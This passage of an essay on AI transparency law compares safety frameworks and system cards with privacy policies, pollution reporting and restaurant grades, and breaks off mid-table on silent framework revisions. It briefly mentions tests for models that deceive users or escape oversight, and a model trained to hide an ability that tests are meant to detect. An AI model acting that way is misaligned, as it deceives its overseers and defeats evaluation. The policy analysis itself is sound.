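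Transparency reports vary far more in length. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is 60 pages long, according to a presentation from McMaster University (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists 122 pages for a card covering Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. The April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 is 232 pages long, according to the personal blog kingjinsight. The totals below assume that each of the twelve developers publishes four such reports a year.

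| If the average report were as long as | Pages in 48 reports | Hours for reports | Hours including frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's (60 pages) | 2,880 | 96 | 120 |
| Claude Opus and Sonnet's (122 pages) | 5,856 | 195 | 219 |
| Claude Opus 4.7's (232 pages) | 11,136 | 371 | 395 |

Four reports per developer is probably too many for the smaller developers and too few for the busiest, and many reports are shorter than Anthropic's. I would not put much weight on any one row, but the total is probably in the low hundreds of hours.

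The middle estimate of 219 hours is close to the 244 hours for privacy policies, but each American would have to spend those 244 hours separately, because each visits different sites and gives their own consent. No one consents to a safety framework, so one specialist can read the documents and share the findings with everyone else. At the $35.86 an hour that McDonald and Cranor used for time at work, 219 hours would cost about $8,000, compared with their national estimate of $781 billion for privacy policies.

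Analysing a document takes longer than reading it once at normal speed. When McDonald and Cranor asked people five simple questions about privacy policies of about 2,500 words, the typical participant needed 23 or 24 minutes, more than twice the time it takes to read one through. At that ratio, the middle estimate rises to more than 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Checking a document against its previous version, or against what the company did, would take longer still. But a handful of competent people could cover all the documents, which was never possible with privacy policies.

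### The professional readers

Several groups already do some of this work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has catalogued the elements that safety frameworks share. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a service called AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, found that developers' own accounts of their revisions fail to clearly identify about two thirds of the material changes.

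Others focus on system cards. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, compared what developers had tested for, such as whether a model deceives its users or escapes oversight, and noted where it found no tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools or on settings unavailable to the public. The analysis added that this is common across the industry.

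Professional readers do catch problems, but there are few of them, and they mostly read the same documents for different purposes. According to Zhu, nearly all earlier assessments scored a framework at a single moment. The exceptions were the Midas Project's log and Stelling and colleagues' list of changes for two developers. A developer could therefore have weakened a commitment between scorings with a fair chance that only one small nonprofit would notice. Journalists can bring a finding to a much larger audience, but a reporter on a deadline is unlikely to compare two versions of a framework line by line. Press coverage probably depends on a specialist having done that first.

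One published analysis can serve everyone, but because everyone can use it without paying, hardly anyone has a reason to fund it in advance. Bakos and colleagues describe a similar worry about consumer contracts, where each buyer would prefer that another buyer did the reading. Most of the readers above work for universities and nonprofits, which rely on grants, donations and public funds. Any of these institutions could move on to another subject when its funding or interests change.

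Letting the companies pay instead creates a conflict of interest, as privacy certification shows. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies and investigated complaints against the sites that carried its seal, which were also its customers. McDonald and Cranor cite a study which found that companies with the seal typically had less protective privacy policies than companies without it.

Government offices could be the steadiest readers. Large developers in New York and Illinois must pay fees, which give the regulators there an income that doesn't depend on donors or on pleasing one company. California's law has no such fee. The EU's AI Office receives each update to a signatory's framework within five business days, along with a changelog, so it could track revisions across all the signatories. But an office that only has to receive a document can file it unread. The wording of the statutes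 will probably matter less than how many people these offices assign to the work and whether those people can judge a test for biological weapons knowledge.

Privacy policies had professional readers too. The Federal Trade Commission's staff read hundreds of them for the surveys of 1998 and 2000, and academics still read them. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford team analysed the policies governing six AI developers' chatbots. Finding the documents took some work. The team followed links from each company's main policy, then opened new accounts to see which other documents appeared. They found that OpenAI relied on at least six. All six companies appeared to use customers' chats to train their models by default.

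That finding is useful, and few customers would have reached it alone. But such studies cover a handful of companies at a time, while the average American visited well over a thousand sites a year. Full coverage is easier for AI, because so few companies develop the most capable models that a reader could cover all of them.

### Longer documents

System cards have grown quickly. Workroom Productions, a software-testing consultancy, found six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, which includes an analysis by a psychologist (*How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?*, 2026). Anthropic also published a card for Claude Opus 4.7 that month, so anyone following Anthropic alone had more than 430 pages to read, which would take over 14 hours at normal speed.

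Much of this growth helps professional readers, because a six-page assessment contains little to check. Specialists can also divide a long card by subject. In the 122-page Claude card, the Future of Life Institute counted 36 pages on the most severe risks, which an expert could read in little more than an hour. Extra length in a privacy policy is much less useful, since the intended reader is one person who wants to use a website.

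Length harms readers when the important facts are hard to find. Anthropic's explanation of the changes in version 3.0 of its framework came to 14,274 words, nearly an hour of reading, and Zhu judged that it clearly identified only 28 of 86 material changes. Timing makes this worse because a transparency report can come out on the same day as the model, so customers may be using the model before any outsider has finished the report. A small nonprofit that can read one 200-page card may also have to skip the next, which benefits the developer that publishes second.

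### Machine-readable privacy policies

Muris hoped P3P would let software do the reading that people would not. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published P3P in 2002. Each website would describe its practices in a standard code that the user's browser could check.

P3P policies came in a full version and a compact one. The compact version was a string of short codes that covered only cookies. For example, one code meant that the site collected financial information, and another meant that it did not keep data permanently. Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these strings to decide which cookies to accept. By default, it blocked cookies from outside companies if they came without a compact policy or if the policy described practices Microsoft classed as unsatisfactory.

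This gave websites a strong reason to post a compact policy, but not necessarily a true one. In *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), researchers at Carnegie Mellon collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to look for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. They found errors in 11,176 of the policies, about a third. Among the 100 most-visited websites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. The policies of 134 sites with a TRUSTe seal also contained errors. These figures are minimums, because the software could not detect policies that were correctly written but false.

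Many of the errors were typing mistakes, and companies that ran several sites often repeated the same one. But 98% of the invalid policies got their cookies past Internet Explorer's default filter. The browser ignored codes it did not recognise, and under P3P a missing code meant that the site did not engage in that practice. A site could therefore pass by leaving out any code that would trigger the filter. Leon and colleagues found thousands of sites with identical invalid policies, which had circulated as a way around the filter.

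Cranor (2002) anticipated this problem in a message to a P3P mailing list, objecting to a proposed policy that would satisfy the browser but include an extra code that in effect meant "just kidding". Regulators in several countries agreed that year that P3P policies were legally binding. But by 2010 the FTC had not brought a case over a false one, and sites had little to fear from posting nonsense.

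Low adoption limited P3P too. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues) found it on only 10% of the sites in the top 20 results of typical web searches, so a user who insisted on P3P would have had to avoid most sites.

Given this history, a blank field in the machine-readable risk summaries that Illinois will require should count as a missing answer, not as good news, and someone should penalise false entries. Illinois at least has far fewer companies to check.

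Outsiders can also build the structured data themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a database that, as of June 2026, held 101,955 reported test results for 5,816 AI models. The database gathers results from testing software, public leaderboards and contributors, so it does not rely on each developer to fill in a form. This makes it easier to see which tests a developer left out, although including a result doesn't prove it is correct.

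### Language models as readers

Language models can read ordinary prose, so the company does not need to translate its policy into code. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to compare successive versions of safety frameworks. The models traced each commitment from one version to the next, assessed whether it had become stronger or weaker, and checked whether the developer had mentioned the change in its account. This produced 710 entries, each with quotations that Zhu checked against the documents.

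Zhu then repeated the exercise to see how consistent the answers were. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

| Question | Agreement among three runs of the same model | Agreement of two other Claude models with the final answers, on a sample |
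|---|---|---|
| Is the change material? | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| What happened to the commitment? | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Did the developer's account identify the change? | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The models were very consistent about what had changed in the text, but less so about whether a vague remark in a changelog counted as disclosing the change. A regulator would have to settle that before accusing a developer of hiding something. Zhu reread 249 disputed entries and, after a further check, had changed 125 of the answers about disclosure.

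No second person judged the entries independently, so these figures show that the models agree with one another and with Zhu, but not that they are right. All the models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, and Anthropic's framework was among the documents. I don't see evidence that this biased the results, but a regulator using the same method would be wise to include models from several companies.

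Language models could still help most with the shortage of readers. A small nonprofit could have one compare every new framework with the previous version on the day it appeared, then review the doubtful cases itself. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) presents an automated system for scoring the documentation of AI models. In its analysis of 100 model cards, about 65% covered safety evaluation, though often only superficially. A system that only checked for the right headings would give the superficial cards undeserved credit, much as the FTC's lenient scoring once did for websites. Developers may also learn to write for automated readers, as website operators did for Internet Explorer.

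A language model can read the documents faster than a person can, but it does not have access to more information. Neither can examine the internal testing tools used for some of the results that Simula questioned.

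## What readers can do with what they learn

Someone who reads and understands a privacy notice can usually only accept the terms or go without the service. The company will not renegotiate the terms for one customer. Going without may be unrealistic if an employer, a school or most of the person's friends use the service.

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, doubted that better-informed readers would fix notice and consent. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he used "privacy self-management" for the prevailing approach, in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the pros and cons. Their consent then legitimises almost anything a company does with the data.

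He described two problems that would defeat even a rational person who had all the facts about each company. The first is scale. Too many companies hold data for anyone to manage each one separately. The second is aggregation, because many harms appear only when somebody combines data from different places. A supermarket's purchase records, a phone's location history and a fitness tracker's log may each look harmless, but a data broker that buys all of them might work out that a customer is pregnant or ill. None of the companies that collected the data could have warned her of this in its notice, because none knew what the others would sell.

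Solove saw no easy solution, because consent is often not meaningful, but laws that decide for people take away even more of their freedom to choose. He suggested that people manage their privacy only selectively, and that the law pay more attention to later uses of data and contain more substantive rules.

### What consent banners measure

European law has stricter requirements for consent than American law does. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and expressed by a clear action. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for any cookie that is not strictly necessary. By mid-2018, about 62% of popular European websites displayed a cookie banner.

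Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banner on a German e-commerce website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. One version listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box beside each. Of the visitors who made an all-or-nothing choice, 0.16% accepted everything when the boxes started empty, compared with 83.55% when they started ticked. Either way, a visitor who just pressed "Submit" got whatever the website had selected.

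*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller experiment in which 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them consent pop-ups as they browsed.

| Change to the banner | Effect on consent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance instead of empty | Acceptance of everything rose from 0.16% to 83.55% | Utz and colleagues |
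| The same difference, in one banner supplier's records from 2,000 websites | 5.59% with empty boxes, 98.84% with ticked ones | Utz and colleagues |
| "Reject all" button removed from the first page | Up 22–23 percentage points | Nouwens and colleagues |
| Detailed choices added to the first page | Down 8–20 percentage points | Nouwens and colleagues |
| Pop-up that blocks the page instead of a strip across it | None, among people who answered | Nouwens and colleagues |

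The supplier's records come from ordinary use, so other differences between the websites may explain part of that gap. But the experiments support the same conclusion. A company can get much more consent by redesigning the banner, without changing what it does with the data, so a high consent rate is poor evidence that people agree.

Utz and colleagues also asked visitors why they had clicked, and the answers showed consent fatigue. Of the 61 who had clicked and answered the survey, 44 said the banner annoyed them, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, 13 clicked out of habit, and only 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. People could give several reasons, and very few visitors took the survey. Many also misunderstood their options. When asked what would happen if they declined, 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the site, and 12 expected it to behave as if they had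 accepted.

People did use a simple refusal when they could see one. About a third of the answers in the smaller experiment were "reject all", while only 17 of 1,280 picked particular purposes or companies. But when Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular UK sites in 2019, they found that half had no "reject all" button. Only 11.8% met three minimal legal conditions: consent by a clear action, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no boxes ticked in advance. Refusing did not always help either. They cite another study in which 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent advertisers a signal of consent before the visitor had chosen anything.

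### Europe's attempts to reduce the banners

The EU's Digital Services Act restricts "dark patterns", designs that trick or steer people into a choice. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) says that research on banners had some influence on that law, but that the GDPR itself did not change.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more direct remedy in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The Commission wanted to limit consent fatigue, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. People could give or refuse consent with one click and have that choice last six months, or set a preference once in their browser, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Websites would have to obey the browser setting.

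The member states rejected the browser signal. Their negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing cookie rules and lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring an audience and measuring ads matched only to the page's content. A site would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February and must then negotiate with the member states. Germany and France had opposed the Commission's plan because they feared it would hurt European businesses, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany thought the four-month wait was too long and wanted three months.

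The exemptions would probably remove some banners. But the four-month wait applies to each site separately, so it does little to solve Solove's problem of scale. A browser setting would reduce hundreds of decisions to one. IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU* cites one such signal, Global Privacy Control, which several US states have adopted and at least 385,000 websites have implemented. An earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites did not have to respect it. As with the do-not-call list, one request can protect a person well if the law makes companies obey it.

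### Who has leverage over an AI developer

A safety framework asks nobody for consent, so the people who read it need some other way to influence the developer.

Customers can switch developers, but they have little reason to. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects herself, but a customer who leaves a developer with a weak framework hardly changes her own chance of dying in a catastrophe, because the developer still serves everyone else. Large business customers have more leverage, since they can ask questions before signing and write conditions into the contract. But they will probably use it mainly to reduce risks to themselves, such as leaked data or unreliable output, which the state definitions of catastrophic risk mostly leave out.

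Investors can press a company in private or sell their shares, but their interests only partly match the public's. Shareholders profit if releasing a model sooner makes money, and they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the model does. So some might welcome a looser framework.

An insurer has more reason to read disclosures closely if it has agreed to pay for the harm an AI system causes. It can charge a careless developer more, demand particular safeguards or refuse cover. Insurers have this influence only if developers buy insurance against such harm, and an insurer with no past claims data may exclude that harm from its policies. Insurers can also demand confidential information as a condition of cover, so they depend less than other readers on what the law makes public.

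Unlike most readers, employees can compare the document with what they see at work. An engineer who objects to a rushed release can cite a specific part of the published framework, and the company has reason to listen because skilled staff are expensive to replace. But employees who speak up need protection, and their pay may depend on the company's growth, which would give them a reason to stay quiet.

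Legislators can change the rules for every developer at once. State agencies will send them yearly summaries that omit names, but names matter less for writing a law than for pursuing a company. Attorneys general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework or misleading the public, but not for following a weak framework. The European Commission has the most direct power because it can demand changes to a model or restrict its sale.

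### People who never agreed to the risk

A person who dies in an AI-assisted attack on a hospital or a water supply may never have used the model. She could not have protected herself by reading disclosures or closing an account.

A person who uploads an address book also reveals other people's details, so privacy choices can affect people who didn't make them. This problem is milder for privacy than for catastrophic risk, where it is the main case. The state laws count harm to anyone, including people who aren't customers, and most people a given model could harm probably have no contract with its developer.

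A developer can ask its users to accept terms that limit what they can claim after an accident. Those terms generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, so a bystander who is harmed can still sue, and the developer can't reduce that exposure by redesigning its sign-up page.

That exposure may still be too small to make a developer careful enough. The property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk is $1 billion, twice the yearly revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer. A company near that revenue threshold could owe far more than it owns, and once it faced bankruptcy, the threat of owing even more would not deter it much. Victims would also have to show that the model caused the harm, and compensation does little for people who were killed. Bystanders therefore depend mostly on legislators and regulators to act for them before an accident.

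### The Toxics Release Inventory

People who live near a factory are bystanders too. Since 1987, the Toxics Release Inventory has required American manufacturing plants above certain thresholds to report publicly how much of each listed chemical they release. Most of these releases are legal, so a company that reports large releases usually hasn't broken any rule.

Reported releases nevertheless fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, according to Bui and Mayer's *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*. Researchers have examined several possible causes.

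Investors can respond to disclosures by selling shares. When the first figures on companies' toxic emissions came out, some polluters lost market value. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later reduced their emissions. Investors may have read the figures as a sign of waste, or of lawsuits and stricter regulation to come.

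Neighbours are a less certain explanation. Bui and Mayer pointed out that residents find it costly and difficult to organise against a polluter. If buyers avoid polluted areas, falling house prices might put some pressure on polluters without any organising. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that median house prices fell by 2–3% in the affected areas when power plants and other industries joined the inventory in 1998. That suggests people noticed, but lower prices hurt the residents before they hurt the plant.

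Managers also learned from their own reports. Monsanto's chief executive, Richard Mahoney, pledged in 1988 to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. The first figures were only then coming due, so no customer or neighbour had had time to react to them.

It is uncertain how much of the 43% drop the inventory caused, because other environmental rules were tightening over the same years. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui linked refineries' reports to census data on the plants to test the common belief that disclosure caused the reductions. Companies also estimate many of their own releases, and a total in pounds counts a mild chemical the same as a dangerous one. Even so, unlike privacy notices, the inventory lets anyone compare a plant's figure with last year's or with a competitor's.

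### Restaurant grades

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, the model case in *Full Disclosure*, have a weaker record than their reputation suggests. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades, which began in 1998, raised inspection scores by about 5%, raised revenue by about 5% at restaurants with an A, and reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They found that revenue had not responded to hygiene before the grades.

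They estimated the last effect by comparing the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, using other digestive disorders as a further control. This method assumes that illness in both places would have followed the same trend without the grades.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the estimate that restaurant grades reduced illness in Los Angeles. They extended the hospital data from five years to more than twenty and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Illness was already falling from that peak. The original method showed almost the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. Correcting the statistical model reduced the estimate for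 Los Angeles to about zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern and also why the fall began before the grades did. The case that grades prevented illness now looks weak, but hospital admissions vary so much that, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version, even the improved tests could miss a substantial effect.

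The re-analysis did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. Restaurants probably did respond to the grades, although part of the rise in scores could reflect more generous inspectors. Customers seem to respond too. When Yelp, a review website, posted hygiene scores in San Francisco, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

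Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study, despite uncertainty about whether it reduced illness. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators had cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates they identified. Before copying a disclosure law from another state, legislators should probably check whether it reduced the harm or only improved the score.

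Ho and colleagues cite studies of two other kinds of report card. Nursing home ratings led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was minimal. Published heart surgery results left patients as a whole worse off because of how hospitals selected them. A hospital can improve its death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest people, so its score can mislead readers.

### Is mandated disclosure a failure?

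The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against laws that require disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" and gave examples ranging from mortgages to medical consent forms.

They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies explain it well, and ordinary people read it, understand it and use it in an unfamiliar decision. Simpler forms help less than reformers hope, because the decisions are complicated. Each new notice also competes with all the others for attention, although the lawmakers who require it usually consider it alone. Lawmakers keep requiring more disclosure because it looks cheap and offends almost nobody.

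The burden of consent requests looks small partly because officials don't count the time individuals spend on them. The legal scholar Corren has proposed that regulators account for this burden, as they routinely do for the burden of regulation on firms.

Privacy notices closely fit Ben-Shahar and Schneider's description. But the two mainly criticise disclosure meant to help individuals choose, and a law can work another way. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman reviewed the evidence in 2014 and found that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information while changing the behaviour of those who provide it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Mahoney's pledge is an example of a change for the better, and selective hospitals are an example of a change for the worse.

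This reply applies to some disclosure laws, but perhaps to fewer than its supporters would like. It requires a company to expect that somebody will hold the information against it, or to be embarrassed by what it finds. Neither was true of the website operators who posted invalid P3P codes. As Ho and colleagues note, Loewenstein and his co-authors also found a "paucity of data" showing that disclosure policies work. One of the leading examples of success that Loewenstein's group cited was the Los Angeles study.

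The objection that disclosures overload readers is much weaker for AI, because a small number of specialists can do the reading. The objection that disclosure laws let legislatures avoid hard decisions still applies. A legislature can require a safety framework without deciding how safe a model must be, much as earlier ones required privacy policies without deciding what data companies could collect.

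### How AI disclosures compare

The cases suggest that disclosure is most likely to change a company's conduct when it gives people figures they can compare, some reader can put pressure on the company, and the company notices what that reader thinks.

| Disclosure | Comparable figures | Reader with leverage | Does the company notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical, by plant and year | Investors; perhaps neighbours | Yes |
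| Restaurant grades | One grade on a common scale | Diners | Yes |
| Privacy notices | Almost none | Rarely anyone | Seldom |
| AI safety frameworks and transparency reports | Few | Regulators; others to a lesser degree | Probably |
| AI incident reports | Common categories, but no public figures by company | State agencies, the EU's AI Office | Probably |

AI developers probably meet the last condition best. There are few of them, they compete for the same staff and customers, and a critical analysis of a new model can reach their executives within days. Leverage is less consistent. It is strongest in Europe, and in the American states it depends largely on whether a developer has broken a promise specific enough to enforce.

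The disclosures are weakest at letting readers compare companies. Each developer picks the tests and thresholds behind its risk summaries, so one company may call a risk "low" that another would call "high". Investors and insurers therefore cannot use the summaries to rank companies, and legislators cannot use them to tell whether the industry is getting safer. Illinois's machine-readable format will make the summaries easier to collect, but it will not standardize the tests or thresholds behind them.

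New York's new office could use its power over reporting to ask every large developer for a few results from the same tests, run under the same conditions. The risk is the same as with the heart surgeons, since a developer could train a model to do well on those tests or to hide an ability they are meant to detect. The office would have to change the tests often and keep some secret.

The inventory also forced companies to find out things they might not otherwise have measured. A manufacturer it covers cannot omit a chemical from its report by choosing not to find out the total. The state laws do this only in part, since a developer reports on its internal use of a model only if it has chosen to assess that use.

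## What the documents say and how they change

Outsiders can hold a company to its published commitments only if those commitments are specific and outsiders can tell when they change. Privacy policies did badly on both counts. AI safety frameworks contain more that readers could check, but developers often revise them without saying what they changed.

### Longer and vaguer privacy policies

*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) analyzed more than a million English-language policies from over 130,000 websites, with up to two snapshots of each site per year. The snapshots came from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that has saved copies of web pages since 1996. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, an increase of 74%, though the paper calls it a doubling. Between 2000 and 2019, the median reading level rose from the end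 of high school to the first years of college. One website in five also linked to at least one other privacy policy, adding to what a visitor would need to read.

*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) found even longer policies, averaging 1,146 words in 2000 and 4,191 in 2021. Wagner's sample contained more popular websites, and she took more trouble to retrieve full texts. New laws accounted for some of the growth. Policies that mentioned California's Consumer Privacy Act grew by about 1,100 words in the six months around its start in January 2020, while the others did not grow. Some of those words presumably told people about their new rights, so extra length is not always bad. But Wagner concluded that the new laws had mostly produced more bloated policies describing more invasive practices.

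The added text was often vague. Amos and colleagues found that "may collect" and "may include" were among the phrases that spread most, with the share of policies containing each rising by more than 20 percentage points. A company that says it "may collect" a visitor's location tells the visitor little, because the statement is true whether or not the company collects it. By 2021, 72% of the sentences in the policies Wagner studied contained at least one word from a list of obfuscating terms, such as "mainly" or "significant". This measure is crude, since such words are sometimes accurate.

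Legal scholars and computer scientists have tried to measure vagueness more carefully. *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) presented a score for comparing the vagueness of policies, so that a regulator could find the vaguest and test whether mandatory notices were clearer than voluntary ones. The score draws on a taxonomy of conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("typically"), possibilities ("may") and loose quantities ("some"). In survey experiments, Bhatia et al. found that vaguer wording made people less willing to share their data. A company with a vague policy should therefore lose some of the customers who read it, but hardly any customers did.

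Policies also left things out. In *Understanding Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler (2016) checked 261 policies against the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 guidelines and found that the average policy complied with 39% of the guidelines. Amos and colleagues compared policies with other researchers' measurements of web beacons, invisible images that track visitors. About 95% of the 10,000 most popular websites used beacons, but only 26% of policies in 2019 mentioned them. The gap is very large, even though the samples differ and some websites may have left the explanation to the linked policies of outside companies.

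### What AI developers disclose

The longest-running measure of AI disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company makes public, from the sources of its training data to how it enforces its usage policies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
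| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Main source of information | Public documents | Companies' own reports to the index | Companies' own reports; the researchers' search for six companies |

These averages are a poor guide to the trend because the method changed each time. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies used them to publish previously undisclosed information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the 2024 improvement to this change. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the list of indicators and raised the standard for several of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to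 30% in 2025.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for its main model in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points, including Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14).

Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so a company can evidently disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business. IBM and the other high scorers sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publicity alone is unlikely to get much more disclosure from the developers the new laws mainly target.

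Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. They disclosed more about safety testing, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

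The 2025 edition appeared in December, just before California's SB 53 took effect, so it is best treated as a baseline. It is also only loosely related to the safety laws, since a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly by keeping its data and energy use secret.

Stelling and colleagues' assessment is closer to what the laws cover, because its criteria apply to the safety frameworks themselves. But it scores each framework at a single moment, which they recognised as a limitation. They observed that without a list of changes, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer is adapting its framework or weakening it.

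The requirements for reports on a developer's internal use of its models are even looser. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what such a report should contain. They propose questions with definite answers, such as how long models usually work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer could satisfy a general duty to describe its oversight with a paragraph of "may" and "as appropriate", but it would have to answer these questions with figures. Some of the answers would reveal trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues would have developers give the sensitive ones only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

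### Training-data statements that answer the wrong question

A developer can obey a disclosure law completely without helping the people the law was meant to help. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, make this argument about training data, with California's AB 2013 as one of their main examples. They describe three gaps:

- **Specification:** the law requires information that does not serve its stated purpose.
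- **Enforcement:** nobody makes sure that the disclosures are accurate.
- **Outcome:** accurate disclosures do not change what developers do or what the public understands.

The specification gap lets a company comply without disclosing much useful information. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. To comply with AB 2013, the developer posts a statement that its datasets include text from publicly available and licensed sources, some of which may be under copyright. The statement may be true and may be all the law requires, but it would be equally true of nearly every large language model, so she still doesn't know whether her book was used.

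Shen and colleagues distinguish between describing a dataset and giving access to it, and they divide access into levels. At the lowest level, a person submits a document and learns whether it is in the training data. Higher levels would let outsiders see samples of the data or all of it. The novelist needs only the lowest level, but AB 2013 requires only a description. A person who wants to know whether a developer used her medical records has the same problem.

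She cannot easily find out from the model either. A model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, and a passage it does reproduce may have come from a quotation on another website. Outsiders therefore have little chance of catching a false summary by testing the model. Catching one would probably take a complaint from someone with inside knowledge, such as a data supplier or a worker who labelled the data.

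More detailed disclosure could expose datasets that developers treat as valuable secrets, and publishing data that contain personal information would itself invade people's privacy. A service that told people whether particular documents were in a dataset would avoid much of this, although it would have to handle partial matches and short passages that occur in many places. King and colleagues also expected AB 2013 to have a limited effect because it relies on high-level summaries and its enforcement is weak.

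### How Zhu measured silent revision

Websites often revised their privacy policies. Between 2005 and 2017, about a fifth of the sites in Wagner's sample changed at least one sentence in a typical month, and she lists the lack of effective notice of changes as a worrying trend. Neither she nor Amos and colleagues compared each change with what the company had told its users about it, but Zhu made this comparison for AI safety frameworks.

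His collection of the twelve developers' frameworks has 43 files, including nine that developers replaced without changing the version number. Most of those replacements corrected trivial errors, but one changed the framework's scope. In March 2025, Meta posted a new copy of version 1.1 that no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

Zhu also collected what each developer had published about each revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Seven developers had revised their frameworks at least once, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. He traced 12 of these pairs in detail. Four of the 12 were xAI's, and he found no published account of those changes, so the silent revision rate comes from the other eight pairs.

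For each pair, he followed every commitment from the old version to the new one. A commitment is any statement in which the developer undertakes to do something, whether it "must" or only "may". A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strong the obligation is;
- what the developer will disclose;
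- what happens as a result.

Rewording a commitment without changing its force does not count as a change. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Three real changes illustrate the possible answers.

| Developer's change | Developer's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|
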